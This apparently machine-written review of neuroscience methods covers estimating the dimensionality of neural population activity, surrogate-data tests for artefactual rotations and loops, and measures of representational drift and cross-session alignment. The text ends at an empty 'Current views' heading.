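1. Divide the neurons into two spatially separate groups, and divide the recording into training and test periods.
2. In the training period, find a pattern of activity in each group such that the two patterns vary together as much as possible. Repeat this for further pairs of patterns.
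3. Measure how strongly each pair varies together in the test period.
4. Count a dimension as reliable if the relationship in the test period is stronger than chance.

Noise confined to individual neurons cannot produce a lasting relationship between separate groups of neurons. A relationship that arose by chance in the training period should disappear in the test period.

About half of the neural variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animals' behaviour. But the number of reliable dimensions grew with the number of neurons analysed, with no sign of a limit. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, more than 90% of the reliable dimensions had no link to the mice's spontaneous movements or sensory input. Thousands of these dimensions extended across the cortex, with timescales from less than a second to minutes.

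Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, suggests that the dimensions without a measured behavioural correlate may reflect internal states such as hunger or motivation, but he acknowledges that their function is unknown. Some of them may also track behaviour that cameras miss, such as slight changes in muscle tension.

Small recordings can be useful partly because much of the variance is concentrated in a few dimensions. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* compared recordings from monkey visual cortex with simulated networks and found that tens of neurons were enough to identify the dominant patterns of shared activity. Samples of that size would miss most of the weaker dimensions that Manley and colleagues detected.

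In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025) imaged about 2,000 small regions across the brains of larval zebrafish and also analysed recordings from mice. The participation ratio levelled off as they added randomly chosen neurons, which seems to contradict the finding of unlimited growth. Dahmen and colleagues also found a plateau in mouse visual cortex.

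The results can coexist because the participation ratio gives little weight to weak dimensions. Suppose 16 equal dimensions hold half the variance and 1,000 weaker ones share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then about 63. If, in a larger recording, 10,000 weaker dimensions share that half equally, the number of reliable dimensions rises almost tenfold, but the participation ratio rises only to about 64.

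The choice of neurons also affects the measured dimension. Wang and colleagues showed that neurons chosen for their similar activity have a lower participation ratio than the same number chosen at random, because they are more strongly correlated. If researchers start with such a group and add less similar neurons, the dimension keeps rising. Neighbouring neurons often have similar activity, so enlarging an imaged area can have a similar effect and make the dimension seem to grow without limit.

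### Navigation circuits and general cortex

How much the circuit and the task each shape population geometry seems to differ across the brain. The head-direction system has to track one angle as the animal's surroundings change, and a fixed ring does this well. Visual cortex would lose most of the information in a scene if its activity were confined to such a simple surface, and the measured dimension of its activity varies with the stimuli.

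The contrast is partly due to how researchers choose neurons. Grid cells made up only 8 to 26% of the cells in Gardner and colleagues' recordings, and the torus describes one module at a time. Even within a module, cells that combine position with head direction need additional dimensions. Manley and colleagues analysed neurons throughout the cortex without selecting them for a shared function. The whole entorhinal cortex might therefore look much more like the rest of the cortex, with each torus accounting for only a small part of its activity. This objection applies less to the thalamic ring, because that analysis included every recorded cell in the nucleus, whether or not it was tuned to head direction.

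## Statistical tests for structure that smoothness, noise and sampling create

Neural activity can show clear geometry that is unrelated to what the neurons compute. Firing rates change gradually, experimenters smooth them further, and every recording is noisy and covers a limited number of neurons and time points. Any of these can produce waves, loops or a misleading estimate of dimensionality. Researchers therefore compare their results with surrogate data, which keep chosen simple properties of a recording and are otherwise random. This comparison can rule out only explanations based on the properties that the surrogates keep.

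### A random walk that looks like a wave

Imagine 10,000 neurons whose firing rates each take a small random step at every moment, independently of one another. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what principal component analysis returns for such data. They wanted to interpret pictures of how an artificial network's weights move during training, but their mathematics applies to any path of this kind:

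$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

Here x_t is the population's position in state space at moment t, and ξ_t is a random step. Starting from a table of similarities between moments, as Gao and colleagues' proof does, is easier than starting from the covariances between neurons and gives the same non-zero eigenvalues. When the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost perpendicular. If each step has length 1, the squared distance between two positions is therefore approximately the number of steps between them, so the table is practically identical for every such walk.

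Apart from small corrections at the edges and for centring, the inverse of this table has 2 along its diagonal, −1 on either side and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying a sequence by it compares each entry with its two neighbours. A cosine wave keeps its shape under this operation and only changes in size, so cosine waves are the table's eigenvectors. A wave that completes k half-cycles in n steps is multiplied by

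$$2\left[1-\cos\left(\frac{\pi k}{n}\right)\right] \approx \frac{\pi^2k^2}{n^2}$$

The similarity table itself has the reciprocal eigenvalue, n²/(π²k²). These eigenvalues add up to n²/6, so the share of the variance along the k-th component is

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The first component has about 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Over the recording, the first traces half a cycle of a cosine and the second a full cycle. Plotted against each other, they form a smooth arch. Other pairs form Lissajous curves, the looping figures that two oscillations at right angles produce. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched these curves.

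The participation ratio of this walk is only 2.5, and six components capture 90% of its variance. Someone who saw only these numbers and the arch might conclude that a circuit confines the activity to a low-dimensional manifold, although the 10,000 neurons vary independently. Recording more neurons would not expose the mistake, because the formula becomes more accurate as the number of dimensions grows.

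A longer recording can help if activity tends to return to a baseline. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed a random walk that is pulled towards the origin at each step. It resembles a free random walk at first, but its variance later spreads more evenly over the leading components. If the pull removes 1% of the distance to the origin at each step, the walk has a correlation time of about 100 steps and a participation ratio of roughly 100 after 10,000 steps. The ratio for a free walk would still be 2.5.

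### Phantom oscillations

The same problem can arise when neural activity doesn't follow a random walk. Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, showed that wave-shaped components also appear when signals are smooth, or when they are shifted copies of one another. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, point out that such signals are common in neuroscience. Photographs are similarly smooth, in that neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness, and their principal components also resemble waves.

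In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) generated one jagged sequence of 50 random levels, made 1,000 copies and shifted each by a random amount. The principal components of the copies were sine and cosine waves, although the original sequence contained no rhythm. When every shift is equally likely, the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them, and any covariance matrix with this property has waves as its eigenvectors. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same connection for physical systems whose statistics are the same everywhere on a grid.

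Neurons that respond in the same way but at different delays produce shifted copies of one signal. The first two principal components of these signals can resemble a sine and a cosine, which form a loop when plotted against each other. A real rhythm would produce the same loop, so the loop is poor evidence of whether a rhythm exists. Researchers need to check whether the original signals go through repeated cycles.

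### Rotations in motor cortex

Loops are central to a long dispute about how motor cortex produces movement. Churchland and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, reported that population activity rotates briefly through state space while a monkey reaches, and that it rotates in the same direction whichever way the arm moves. They argued that motor cortex acts as a dynamical system, in which preparation sets the starting state and the system's own dynamics then generate the activity that drives the arm. The rival view was that individual neurons represent features of the movement, such as its direction.

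Their method, jPCA, reduces the activity to six principal components and fits the rule

$$\dot{X} = MX, \qquad M_{ij} = -M_{ji}$$

where X is the current state and Ẋ is its rate of change. The condition on M makes the change always perpendicular to the state, so the rule can only produce rotations around the origin. In two dimensions it gives circles. The method then displays the plane with the strongest rotation.

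Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed data from one monkey, with 218 neurons and 108 reaching conditions. They sorted the neurons by the time of their peak firing, averaged over conditions. A wave of activity ran through the sorted population in roughly the same order in each condition. They then divided the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted the three group averages against one another. The resulting curves looked much like the published rotations.

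They then simulated 218 neurons with no resemblance to motor cortex. Each neuron produced a single bump of activity, with a random height in each condition, slightly later than the neuron before it. jPCA found no circles at first, because it subtracts each neuron's average response across conditions, which removed most of what the conditions had in common. Circles appeared when the whole sequence started 150 milliseconds later in half of the conditions. No circles appeared when all the neurons fired at the same time, even with different starting times across conditions.

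Lebedev and colleagues conclude that the rotations illustrate the order in which neurons fire and reveal little about the mechanism. That order could come from connections between the neurons, shared input or successive stages of processing. They also used linear regression to map the monkey's neural activity onto a figure of eight, and the mapping generalised to conditions left out of the fit. Testing on held-out conditions is therefore a weak safeguard when the neurons fire in much the same order in every condition.

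The comparison with regression is limited because the researchers gave the regression its target curve, whereas jPCA has to find one rule, with 15 free numbers, that links each state to the next in all 108 conditions. In their simulation, jPCA found circles only when starting times differed greatly, and the simulation does not show that the monkey's data contained differences that large. It does show that rotations can appear when a firing order is the only realistic feature of motor cortex included.

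### Surrogates that keep means and covariances

Churchland and colleagues had already tried to rule out trivial rotations by shuffling their data. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* describes how the controls became stricter. In 2016, Michaels and colleagues found that jPCA also produced rotations in a model whose neurons simply represented movement, and that the original shuffles did not identify these rotations as trivial. They proposed a shuffle that preserved the covariance between neurons. But shuffling can destroy ordinary features of the data, such as smoothness, and real data may show stronger rotations than shuffled data for that reason alone.

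Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, addressed this problem by generating new data instead of rearranging the old. Their method treats a recording as a block of numbers Z_tkc, the activity of neuron k at time t in condition c. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, which applied the method to activity after a sound ends, gives the equations. The test has five steps:

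1. Subtract means from the block until the average is zero for every moment, every neuron and every condition. Keep the means so that the surrogates can match them.
2. Calculate three covariance tables from the remaining values:

$$\Sigma^T_{ij}=\sum_{k,c}Z_{ikc}Z_{jkc}, \quad \Sigma^K_{ij}=\sum_{t,c}Z_{tic}Z_{tjc}, \quad \Sigma^C_{ij}=\sum_{t,k}Z_{tki}Z_{tkj}$$

3. Among all probability distributions whose expected means and covariances match the recording's, find the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most random.
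4. Draw many surrogate recordings from that distribution and run the original analysis, such as jPCA, on each.
5. Count how often a surrogate gives a result at least as strong as the real data. This fraction is the p-value.

The first table captures how smoothly activity changes over time, the second how neurons vary together, and the third how similar the conditions are. None of them specifies how neurons, times and conditions combine. Suppose neuron B always peaks a quarter of a cycle after neuron A, so that the activity rotates in the same direction in every condition. The first table contains the shared rhythm but sums over neurons. The second sums over time, and the covariance between A and B over a full cycle is zero, so neither shows which neuron leads. A surrogate can therefore match all three tables while B leads A in some conditions and follows it in others, and a single rotation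 rule would fit that surrogate badly.

The rotations in motor cortex passed this test. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* reports that the test confirmed the dynamical structure was not a byproduct of simpler features. This rules out smoothness, correlations between neurons and similarities between conditions as sufficient explanations, to the extent that means and covariances describe them, but it doesn't refute Lebedev and colleagues' account. A firing order that persists across conditions is a relationship between neurons and times, which the surrogates don't preserve, so data with such an order could pass the test whatever mechanism produced it.

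A non-significant result is also hard to interpret when there are few signals. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* compared neural activity with 1,000 surrogates and found significant rotations, but they were no longer significant after the number of neurons was reduced to match the much smaller number of muscle and movement signals. Without this check, a reader might conclude that neural activity rotates and muscle activity does not, when the number of signals alone could explain the difference. As the title implies, a circuit that relies on continuous feedback from the body can also produce rotations, so they do not prove that motor cortex generates the pattern by itself.

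Other evidence for the dynamical view does not depend on finding rotations. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure* also treated recordings as blocks of neurons, times and conditions, but compared how compactly different sets of patterns could describe them. In primary visual cortex, the most compact description built every neuron's responses from a small set of shared response patterns. In primary motor cortex, it built every condition from a small set of patterns across neurons and time. In idealised linear models, the first result occurs when activity reflects external variables, and the second when the same dynamics unfold from different starting states. Among existing models of motor cortex, only the dynamical ones matched the recordings.

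Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, developed a method that searches for rotations even when they account for little variance. This method is open to Lebedev and colleagues' criticism, because a method built to find rotations may find them almost anywhere. But Chen and colleagues identified a rotation in mice at rest, then found that its phase when a randomly timed cue arrived predicted whether the animal would pull a lever. A pattern created by the analysis alone should not predict a later action. The phase might still track something else that affects responding, such as alertness, without causing the response.

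### Errors in counting dimensions

Smoothness can make the dimension of neural activity look too low, and noise can make it look too high. Suppose the shared activity of 100 neurons follows a flat ring, with a variance of 50 along each of its two dimensions, and each neuron adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Given a very long recording, three common methods would give:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
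|---|---|---|
| Components needed for 90% of the variance | 2 | 80 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 7.5 |
| Parallel analysis | 2 | 2 |

The variance threshold fails here because the noise adds a little variance in every direction, so reaching 90% of the total means counting most of that noise variance. The threshold is also arbitrary. For the random walk, raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the number of components from 6 to 12, and 99% requires about 60. Humphries showed that such harmless-looking choices can make the same kind of data seem to support either the strong or the weak principle of dimension reduction.

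Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold with one based on shuffled copies of the recording. Altan and colleagues made 200 copies and set the threshold for each eigenvalue at the 95th percentile of the corresponding eigenvalues from the copies. In the example above, every shuffled eigenvalue would be close to 2, because shuffling spreads the signal's variance evenly over the channels. The ring's two eigenvalues of 51 are far above 2, and the other 98 are below it, at about 1.

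The threshold is higher for shorter recordings. If the example had only 400 independent moments, chance correlations would raise the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled data to about 4.5. Using this threshold helps avoid counting chance correlations as extra dimensions, but it also misses signals too weak to exceed it.

Shuffling in time also destroys each channel's smoothness, so parallel analysis can't rule out smoothness as the source of a dimension. It would find well over ten shared dimensions among independent neurons if applied to 1,000 steps of the 10,000-dimensional random walk. Altan and colleagues smoothed their spike counts with a window wider than their time bins, which may have raised their estimates of embedding dimension somewhat. Gardner and colleagues avoided this problem for grid cells by making surrogates that shift each neuron's whole activity in time, which keeps it smooth.

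Altan and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension by comparing each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Because this method uses only the closest neighbours, it can follow a curved manifold, but it is also sensitive to noise. When the noise is larger than the spacing between points, the nearest neighbours lie in random directions, and the estimate rises towards the number of recorded neurons.

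Both methods were chosen based on simulations that Altan and colleagues published in 2021, with known dimension and noise level. Parallel analysis performed best on flat manifolds and the nearest-neighbour method on curved ones. The simulations also supported removing noise before estimating dimension. One way was to keep only as many principal components as parallel analysis had counted. Another was to split the channels into two halves and train an artificial neural network to compress each half, with a penalty for differences between the two compressed signals. The penalty favours activity that both halves share, much as comparing separate groups of neurons did in Manley and colleagues' recordings.

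Simulations can show that an estimator works on data like the simulated data, but they can't show whether a given recording is similar enough. Here, the choice of estimator depends on whether the manifold is flat or curved, which researchers may not know in advance.

### Enough neurons and enough angles

Methods for finding holes in a cloud of points do not need a variance threshold, but they depend on how densely the points cover the manifold. In *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024) tested this with public recordings of up to 50,000 neurons. Mice saw gratings or a cartoon image, rotated by a random angle on each trial. The researchers averaged the responses over angles about 3° apart and applied persistent homology. Since only the angle varied, they expected the responses to form a circle.

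Ordinary straight-line distances usually gave three or more holes. Distances measured along the manifold, by hopping between neighbouring points, gave the expected single circle in every case except a low-contrast stimulus in one recording, which gave two circles. The two tips of a horseshoe are close in a straight line but far apart along the metal. If a neural manifold bends back on itself in this way, straight-line distances can connect responses to very different angles and create false holes.

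The circle also became less clear when Beshkov and colleagues analysed fewer neurons or divided the rotation into fewer angles. An earlier study of mouse visual areas had used only eight directions, 45° apart, and found circles along with many shapes that were more complicated. If neurons respond to a range of angles narrower than 45°, their responses to neighbouring directions are hardly more alike than their responses to opposite ones, and the order around the circle is lost.

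The choice of neurons can also change the shape. Some cells respond to a grating's orientation but not to its direction of movement, so they respond alike to gratings 180° apart. When the grating rotates through 360°, the responses of a population of such cells go around the circle twice.

Failing to find a circle in a sparse recording is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Finding one shows that the neurons distinguish the angles and respond similarly to similar ones, but not that the wiring confines activity to a circle. The experimenters varied a single angle and averaged out most other changes, so almost any smooth code would form a loop. Beshkov and colleagues could also judge the two distance measures by the shape they expected, whereas researchers exploring an unfamiliar brain area would not know what shape to expect.

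### How reproducible the geometry is

Before comparing the geometry of two brain areas, researchers need to know how consistent each area's geometry is from one set of trials to another. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes*, measured this in 39 recording sessions from ten mice that saw images of different contrasts on their left and right. For each area, he split the trials in half and, within each half, calculated the distance between the average responses to every pair of conditions. He then correlated the rankings of the two sets of distances, where a correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

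This correlation rises with the number of neurons and trials, so Raju used ten neurons from every area and two trials per condition in each half. The average correlation was 0.04. A benchmark that kept each condition's average response but randomly redrew the trial-by-trial deviations, which removed any effect of trial order, predicted 0.11. The shortfall suggests that trial order mattered, although the benchmark may be too high because it treats noise in the measured averages as part of the true geometry.

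A more direct comparison split the same trials into halves in two ways. When one half contained early trials and the other late ones, the correlation between halves was 0.027 lower than when both contained a mixture (P = 0.002), a large difference relative to an average of 0.04. In a separate analysis of four successive blocks of trials, similarity fell by about 0.019 for each additional block between the two being compared. The geometry was therefore changing within a session, over minutes.

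The evidence for differences between areas was weaker. The average correlation was 0.076 in visual areas, 0.067 in motor areas and 0.019 in the hippocampus, but these differences did not survive correction for multiple comparisons, and Raju found no significant regional differences relative to the benchmark. The results therefore don't show that visual cortex has a more stable code. An area's reliability also didn't predict how well a decoder could identify the stimulus or the mouse's response from separate trials. Matching the samples rules out differences in the number of neurons and trials as an explanation, but it doesn't show whether the mouse's alertness, its behaviour, the recording itself or something else changed during a session.

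Raju distinguishes these changes from representational drift, which occurs over days or weeks. They still affect how researchers should measure drift, because two recordings from different days will differ partly for the same reasons that the beginning and end of one session differ. A comparison between days therefore needs a comparison within each day, with the same number of neurons and trials.

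## Recordings of the same neurons over days and weeks

To demonstrate representational drift, neuroscientists have to find the same neurons again and show that their activity grows less like the original over time.

### Finding the same neurons again

Most of these experiments use calcium imaging. The neurons contain a protein that glows more brightly when they are active, and a microscope films them through a window or lens in the skull. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues followed neurons in mice for about a month (*Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, 2017). They identified the active cells in each day's film separately, matched cells across days that had similar positions and neighbours, and checked every match by eye.

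Matching neurons across sessions becomes harder as sessions are added. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, imaged more than 110,000 neurons in six mice over 47 days. They could match only about 100/*N* per cent of the cells across *N* sessions, which is about half between any two sessions and roughly 7% across 14. Some cells drop out because they fall silent, and software that detects cells by their flashes of activity cannot find them. An analysis restricted to cells found every day may therefore omit some of the neurons that changed most.

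Electrodes detect spikes directly, but the experimenter cannot see which cell produced them. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recognised neurons by the shape of their spikes. They cemented a thin probe to each mouse's skull to limit the probe's movement relative to the brain, and followed 379 neurons in six mice. Over 32 days, the median correlation between a neuron's first and last spike shapes was 0.97, compared with 0.31 between different neurons on the same day.

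### Measuring drift

One measure of drift compares population vectors, which list every neuron's average response to one stimulus or place. Researchers correlate the vectors from pairs of days and plot the correlation against the time between the days. If the code drifts, the correlation keeps falling as the gap grows, whereas noise around a fixed code lowers the correlation by about the same amount at every gap.

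In Peters and colleagues' mice, which walked around a figure-of-eight maze, the correlation fell from 0.47 between neighbouring sessions to 0.12 at the longest separation. An exponential curve fitted the decline well:

$$\rho(\Delta t) = A\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

Here Δt is the number of sessions between the two recordings, A is about 0.5 and τ is 9.5 sessions, or roughly 33 days. Peters and colleagues extrapolate that the similarity would eventually fall to chance, but their recordings lasted less than 1.5τ, so a small stable component could remain.

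Unreliable neurons have low correlations even within a day. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, correct for this with a representational drift index:

$$RDI = \frac{CC_{within} - CC_{between}}{CC_{within} + CC_{between}}$$

The two terms are the correlations between trials in the same session and between trials in different sessions. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, the index is 0.33. It is close to 0 for a stable neuron and close to 1 for one that responds reliably within each session but differently across sessions.

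The other common measure is how much accuracy a decoder loses when researchers train it on one day's recordings and test it on another's. The two measures can disagree. A large change in the decoder's null space lowers the correlation between population vectors without affecting the decoder's output, while even a small change along the directions the decoder uses can make its output much less accurate.

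### From the hippocampus to visual cortex

Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Four mice ran along a familiar track in ten sessions over 45 days, and each session involved a different subset of their place cells. About 25% of the cells with a place field in one session also had one five days later, and about 15% did after 30 days. These figures probably exaggerate the turnover, because a cell that narrowly misses the statistical threshold counts as lost. Cells that regained a field usually fired in the same place as before. A decoder that used only the recurring cells could therefore locate a mouse on the 84-centimetre track to within about 13 centimetres a month after training.

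In parietal cortex, neurons also changed what they responded to. Driscoll and colleagues recorded from five mice running through a virtual T-shaped maze, where the colour of the first walls indicated whether to turn left or right. On a typical day, about 29% of active neurons carried information about the trial type, but only about 2% did so on every day the researchers found them. Neurons gained, lost or shifted their peaks of activity, though few switched their preference from one trial type to the other. The share of neurons with a peak stayed constant.

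The mice needed this area to perform the task. When Driscoll and colleagues suppressed its activity in other trained mice, accuracy fell from about 85% to just above chance, even weeks after learning. The suppression may have spread to neighbouring areas, but the result makes it less likely that the drift was limited to neurons the behaviour did not depend on.

The largest changes were in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. Schoonover and colleagues presented four or eight neutral odours every eight days. Neurons' responses in one half of a day's trials predicted those in the other half with an R² of 0.94, but R² fell to 0.52 for responses eight days apart and 0.08 for responses 32 days apart. By the end, a classifier trained on the first day's responses identified odours little better than chance.

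These mice had no task, so Schoonover and colleagues paired one odour with a foot shock in another group. The shocked mice kept retreating from that odour throughout the experiment, even though their neural responses to it drifted about as fast as their responses to neutral odours. The researchers question whether piriform cortex can be the part of the brain that establishes an odour's identity.

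Deitch and colleagues (2021) analyzed public recordings from mice that repeatedly watched the same natural films, and found drift over minutes to days in several visual areas. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, a later analysis of data from the same source, describes a 30-second film that the mice saw ten times in each of three sessions. Three sessions are enough to detect change but too few to show how it progresses over many weeks.

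Marks and Goard imaged primary visual cortex weekly for five to seven weeks and found that drift depended on the stimulus. Twelve mice viewed striped gratings at twelve orientations, and 96% of the orientation-tuned neurons kept the same preferred orientation or shifted to an adjacent one. Responses to a natural film changed much more, with individual peaks of activity appearing and disappearing. About a fifth of the neurons responded to both stimuli, and even these drifted more for the film. Losing track of neurons between sessions would have affected both stimuli, so it cannot easily explain the difference. But the difference was small or absent in three mice, and Marks and Goard could not find out why.

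Drift also differs between variables, so a single rate for the whole cortex would be misleading. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* reports that over five days in this area, which is involved in navigation, decoders for the animal's surroundings and for the outcome of a trial kept their accuracy better than decoders for its choice of movement. *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* (2026) describes individual neurons in mouse motor cortex whose activity during a practised grasp remained stable for more than a month.

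### Visual cortex in people

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, used fMRI data from eight people who viewed thousands of photographs over a year. For each session, they fitted a model that predicted each voxel's response from the orientations and fineness of detail in a picture, then tested that model on every other session. This let them compare sessions even though most photographs appeared in only one or a few.

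In all eight people, the models' accuracy fell as the gap between sessions grew. The decline disappeared when Roth and Merriam removed each voxel's average response in each session, so most of the drift came from slow changes in the voxels' baselines. The differences between the patterns for different pictures did not become significantly less similar over time. This fits a baseline shift, which adds the same amount to a voxel's response to every picture and so leaves the differences between pictures unchanged. Falling arousal over months of scanning could produce such a shift without any change in what individual neurons respond to.

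Evidence for drift elsewhere in the human brain is weaker. *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* used fMRI to study the insula, a region that processes taste. Decoders identified tastes less accurately across days than within a day, but the difference was barely significant (P = 0.044), and there was no significant loss for odours.

Signals averaged over many neurons can also hide drift. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* (2025) describes decoders for planned eye movements in monkey parietal cortex that still performed above chance after more than 100 days in one animal and 900 in another. Ultrasound measures changes in blood flow that reflect the combined activity of many neurons, so individual neurons could have changed considerably if their neighbours compensated.

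### Relations that survive

Every neuron's activity can change while the relations between activity patterns stay the same. When neuron C takes over neuron A's role in the flat-ring example, the patterns for north and south change from (15, 10, 10) and (5, 10, 10) to (10, 10, 15) and (10, 10, 5). The two patterns are still 10 units apart, and all the other distances around the ring are unchanged. Such a change is an orthogonal transformation, which means a rotation or reflection of state space.

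To test whether relations between activity patterns are preserved, researchers compare tables of pattern similarities across days, much as Raju did within a session. This method doesn't require matching neurons across days, so errors in tracking neurons cannot produce the result. Deitch and colleagues found that the relations between patterns stayed stable in mouse visual cortex. Peters and colleagues found drift consistent with an orthogonal transformation in visual, retrosplenial, somatosensory and motor cortex.

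Over time, the hippocampus's maps of one environment can become as different from each other as maps of two environments, so an animal might mistake a familiar place for a new one. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* (2022) describes information about the environment that survives these changes. In *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*, mice explored two familiar tracks for two weeks, and the code for each track changed while the difference between the codes persisted. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes similar results for two boxes, from electrode recordings over two and a quarter days.

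Piriform cortex is an exception. Schoonover and colleagues found that the similarities between neural responses to different odours also changed, and similarity tables from distant days differed almost as much as if the odour labels had been shuffled. The odours they tested were chemically very different, and relations between similar odours might be more stable.

The olfactory bulb, which sends smell signals to piriform cortex, seems to behave differently. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds*, report that its responses rotated through state space over seven to nine days while the relations between odours stayed broadly stable, although the angle between the patterns for two very similar mixtures grew over a week. The amount of drift in the bulb is uncertain, because *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory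 bulb* (2023) describes single-neuron responses that stayed relatively stable over months.

### Decoders that last

As the ring example shows, a fixed decoder can fail even when drift preserves distances. To keep working, the decoder must also read activity along directions that the drift does not affect.

*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* looks for such directions in recordings from four of Driscoll and colleagues' mice. Linear decoders trained on one day became less accurate as the gap between training and testing grew. But a single decoder trained on data from all the days recovered position, speed and heading reasonably well, and much better than it would have if the code had drifted at random. This suggests that some directions carried usable information throughout.

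The shared decoder still performed significantly worse than a new decoder trained for each day, so part of the drift lay outside its null space. It matched the daily decoders when its weights were allowed to change by about 12 to 25% between sessions. The shared decoder was also trained on all the days at once, whereas a brain cannot use tomorrow's activity to choose today's readout. In piriform cortex, combining data from several earlier days did not improve Schoonover and colleagues' classifier on later days, so a lasting set of directions may not exist there.

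Natraj and colleagues (2025) recorded from the surface of the cortex in people with paralysis while they imagined simple movements. The distances between the movements' activity patterns were stable, but the manifold's position in state space shifted from day to day within limits. The researchers sampled activity across many days to find decision boundaries that kept working despite these shifts. These boundaries allowed long-term control of a robotic arm and hand through a brain-computer interface.

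### Aligning two sessions

Researchers who cannot record the same neurons for months can still test whether the population's shared patterns persist. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, recorded from six monkeys that made the same reaches over periods of three weeks to about two years. The electrodes picked up different neurons over time, so even an unchanged code would have looked different in each recording.

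They used canonical correlation analysis to align the sessions:

1. Reduce each day's activity to a few principal components, ten for primary motor cortex.
2. Put the trials in the same order by target, so that each column of both tables represents the same moment of the same kind of reach.
3. Find a weighted sum of the components on each day such that the two sums are as strongly correlated as possible.
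4. Repeat for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

A single calculation finds all the pairs:

$$Q_A^{T} Q_B = U S V^{T}$$

Q_A and Q_B contain the time courses of the two days' components, transformed so that the components within each day are uncorrelated and equal in size. U and V contain the weights that match the two sets, and the diagonal of S contains the resulting correlations. For example, the two components might follow the cosine and sine of the heading on one day, and the sine and minus the cosine on another. Comparing each component with its counterpart gives correlations of zero, although the activity traces the same ring on both days. Alignment corrects for the quarter-turn between the days and gives correlations of one.

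After alignment, activity in one monkey's primary motor cortex was 93% as similar across days as between two sets of trials from a single day, compared with 38% before alignment. A decoder trained on the first day predicted hand velocity from later aligned activity almost as well as a new decoder did. Gallego and colleagues found similar results in premotor and somatosensory cortex, and concluded that stable shared patterns underlie stable behaviour.

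### How alignment can manufacture agreement

Canonical correlation analysis finds the best match available, even between unrelated signals. For two recordings of ten-dimensional random noise, the strongest correlation after alignment would typically be:

| Independent moments in each recording | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 1.00 |

Neural activity is smooth, so a recording contains far fewer independent samples than time bins. This can inflate correlations measured on the same trials used to find the weights, so the two steps should use separate trials. Gallego and colleagues used the same trials for both steps, but their large number of trials limits the inflation, and the within-day comparison is inflated in a similar way.

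Their alignment also used the target of every trial, even when they were trying to identify the target from premotor activity before the monkey moved. In one example, a classifier was right 73% of the time when trained and tested on the same day, 23% on another day without alignment, and 54% with it. Some of that improvement could come from target information used in the alignment, unless the trials used for alignment and testing were separate.

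Two quite different codes might align well even on held-out trials, because both days contain the same reaches and any two smooth codes for time and direction may share many slow patterns. Gao and colleagues' bound for a similar task was about ten dimensions, the same number that Gallego and colleagues kept for motor cortex. Researchers need a control that keeps the task and the smoothness but changes the code.

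Gallego and colleagues ran several controls. In one, they multiplied the activity by a slow cosine wave, which kept it smooth but distorted its time course during each reach. In another, they used surrogate data that preserved the covariances between neurons and between reach directions, but not those over time. Alignment was worse in both. The surrogates did not preserve smoothness, so the first control is more informative about whether smoothness alone could explain the alignment.

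They also simulated neurons whose activity depended only on the direction and speed of the hand. The simulated activity aligned fairly well, but significantly less well than the real recordings. A more detailed model of how neural activity depends on movement might narrow the gap.

Canonical correlation analysis can stretch and skew the activity as well as rotate it, so a high correlation after alignment also does not show that the distances between activity patterns were preserved. For example, it would match a circle perfectly with a long, thin ellipse. A method that allowed only rotations and reflections would detect the difference.

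Alignment also does not show whether individual neurons drifted. The result would be the same if the electrodes sampled different members of a stable population or if the neurons exchanged roles while their shared patterns persisted. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (2023) reports that the same method aligned motor cortical activity well between different monkeys making the same reaches. Successful alignment across days may therefore reflect features common to any brain that has learned the task, rather than the persistence of one animal's particular code.

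### Current views

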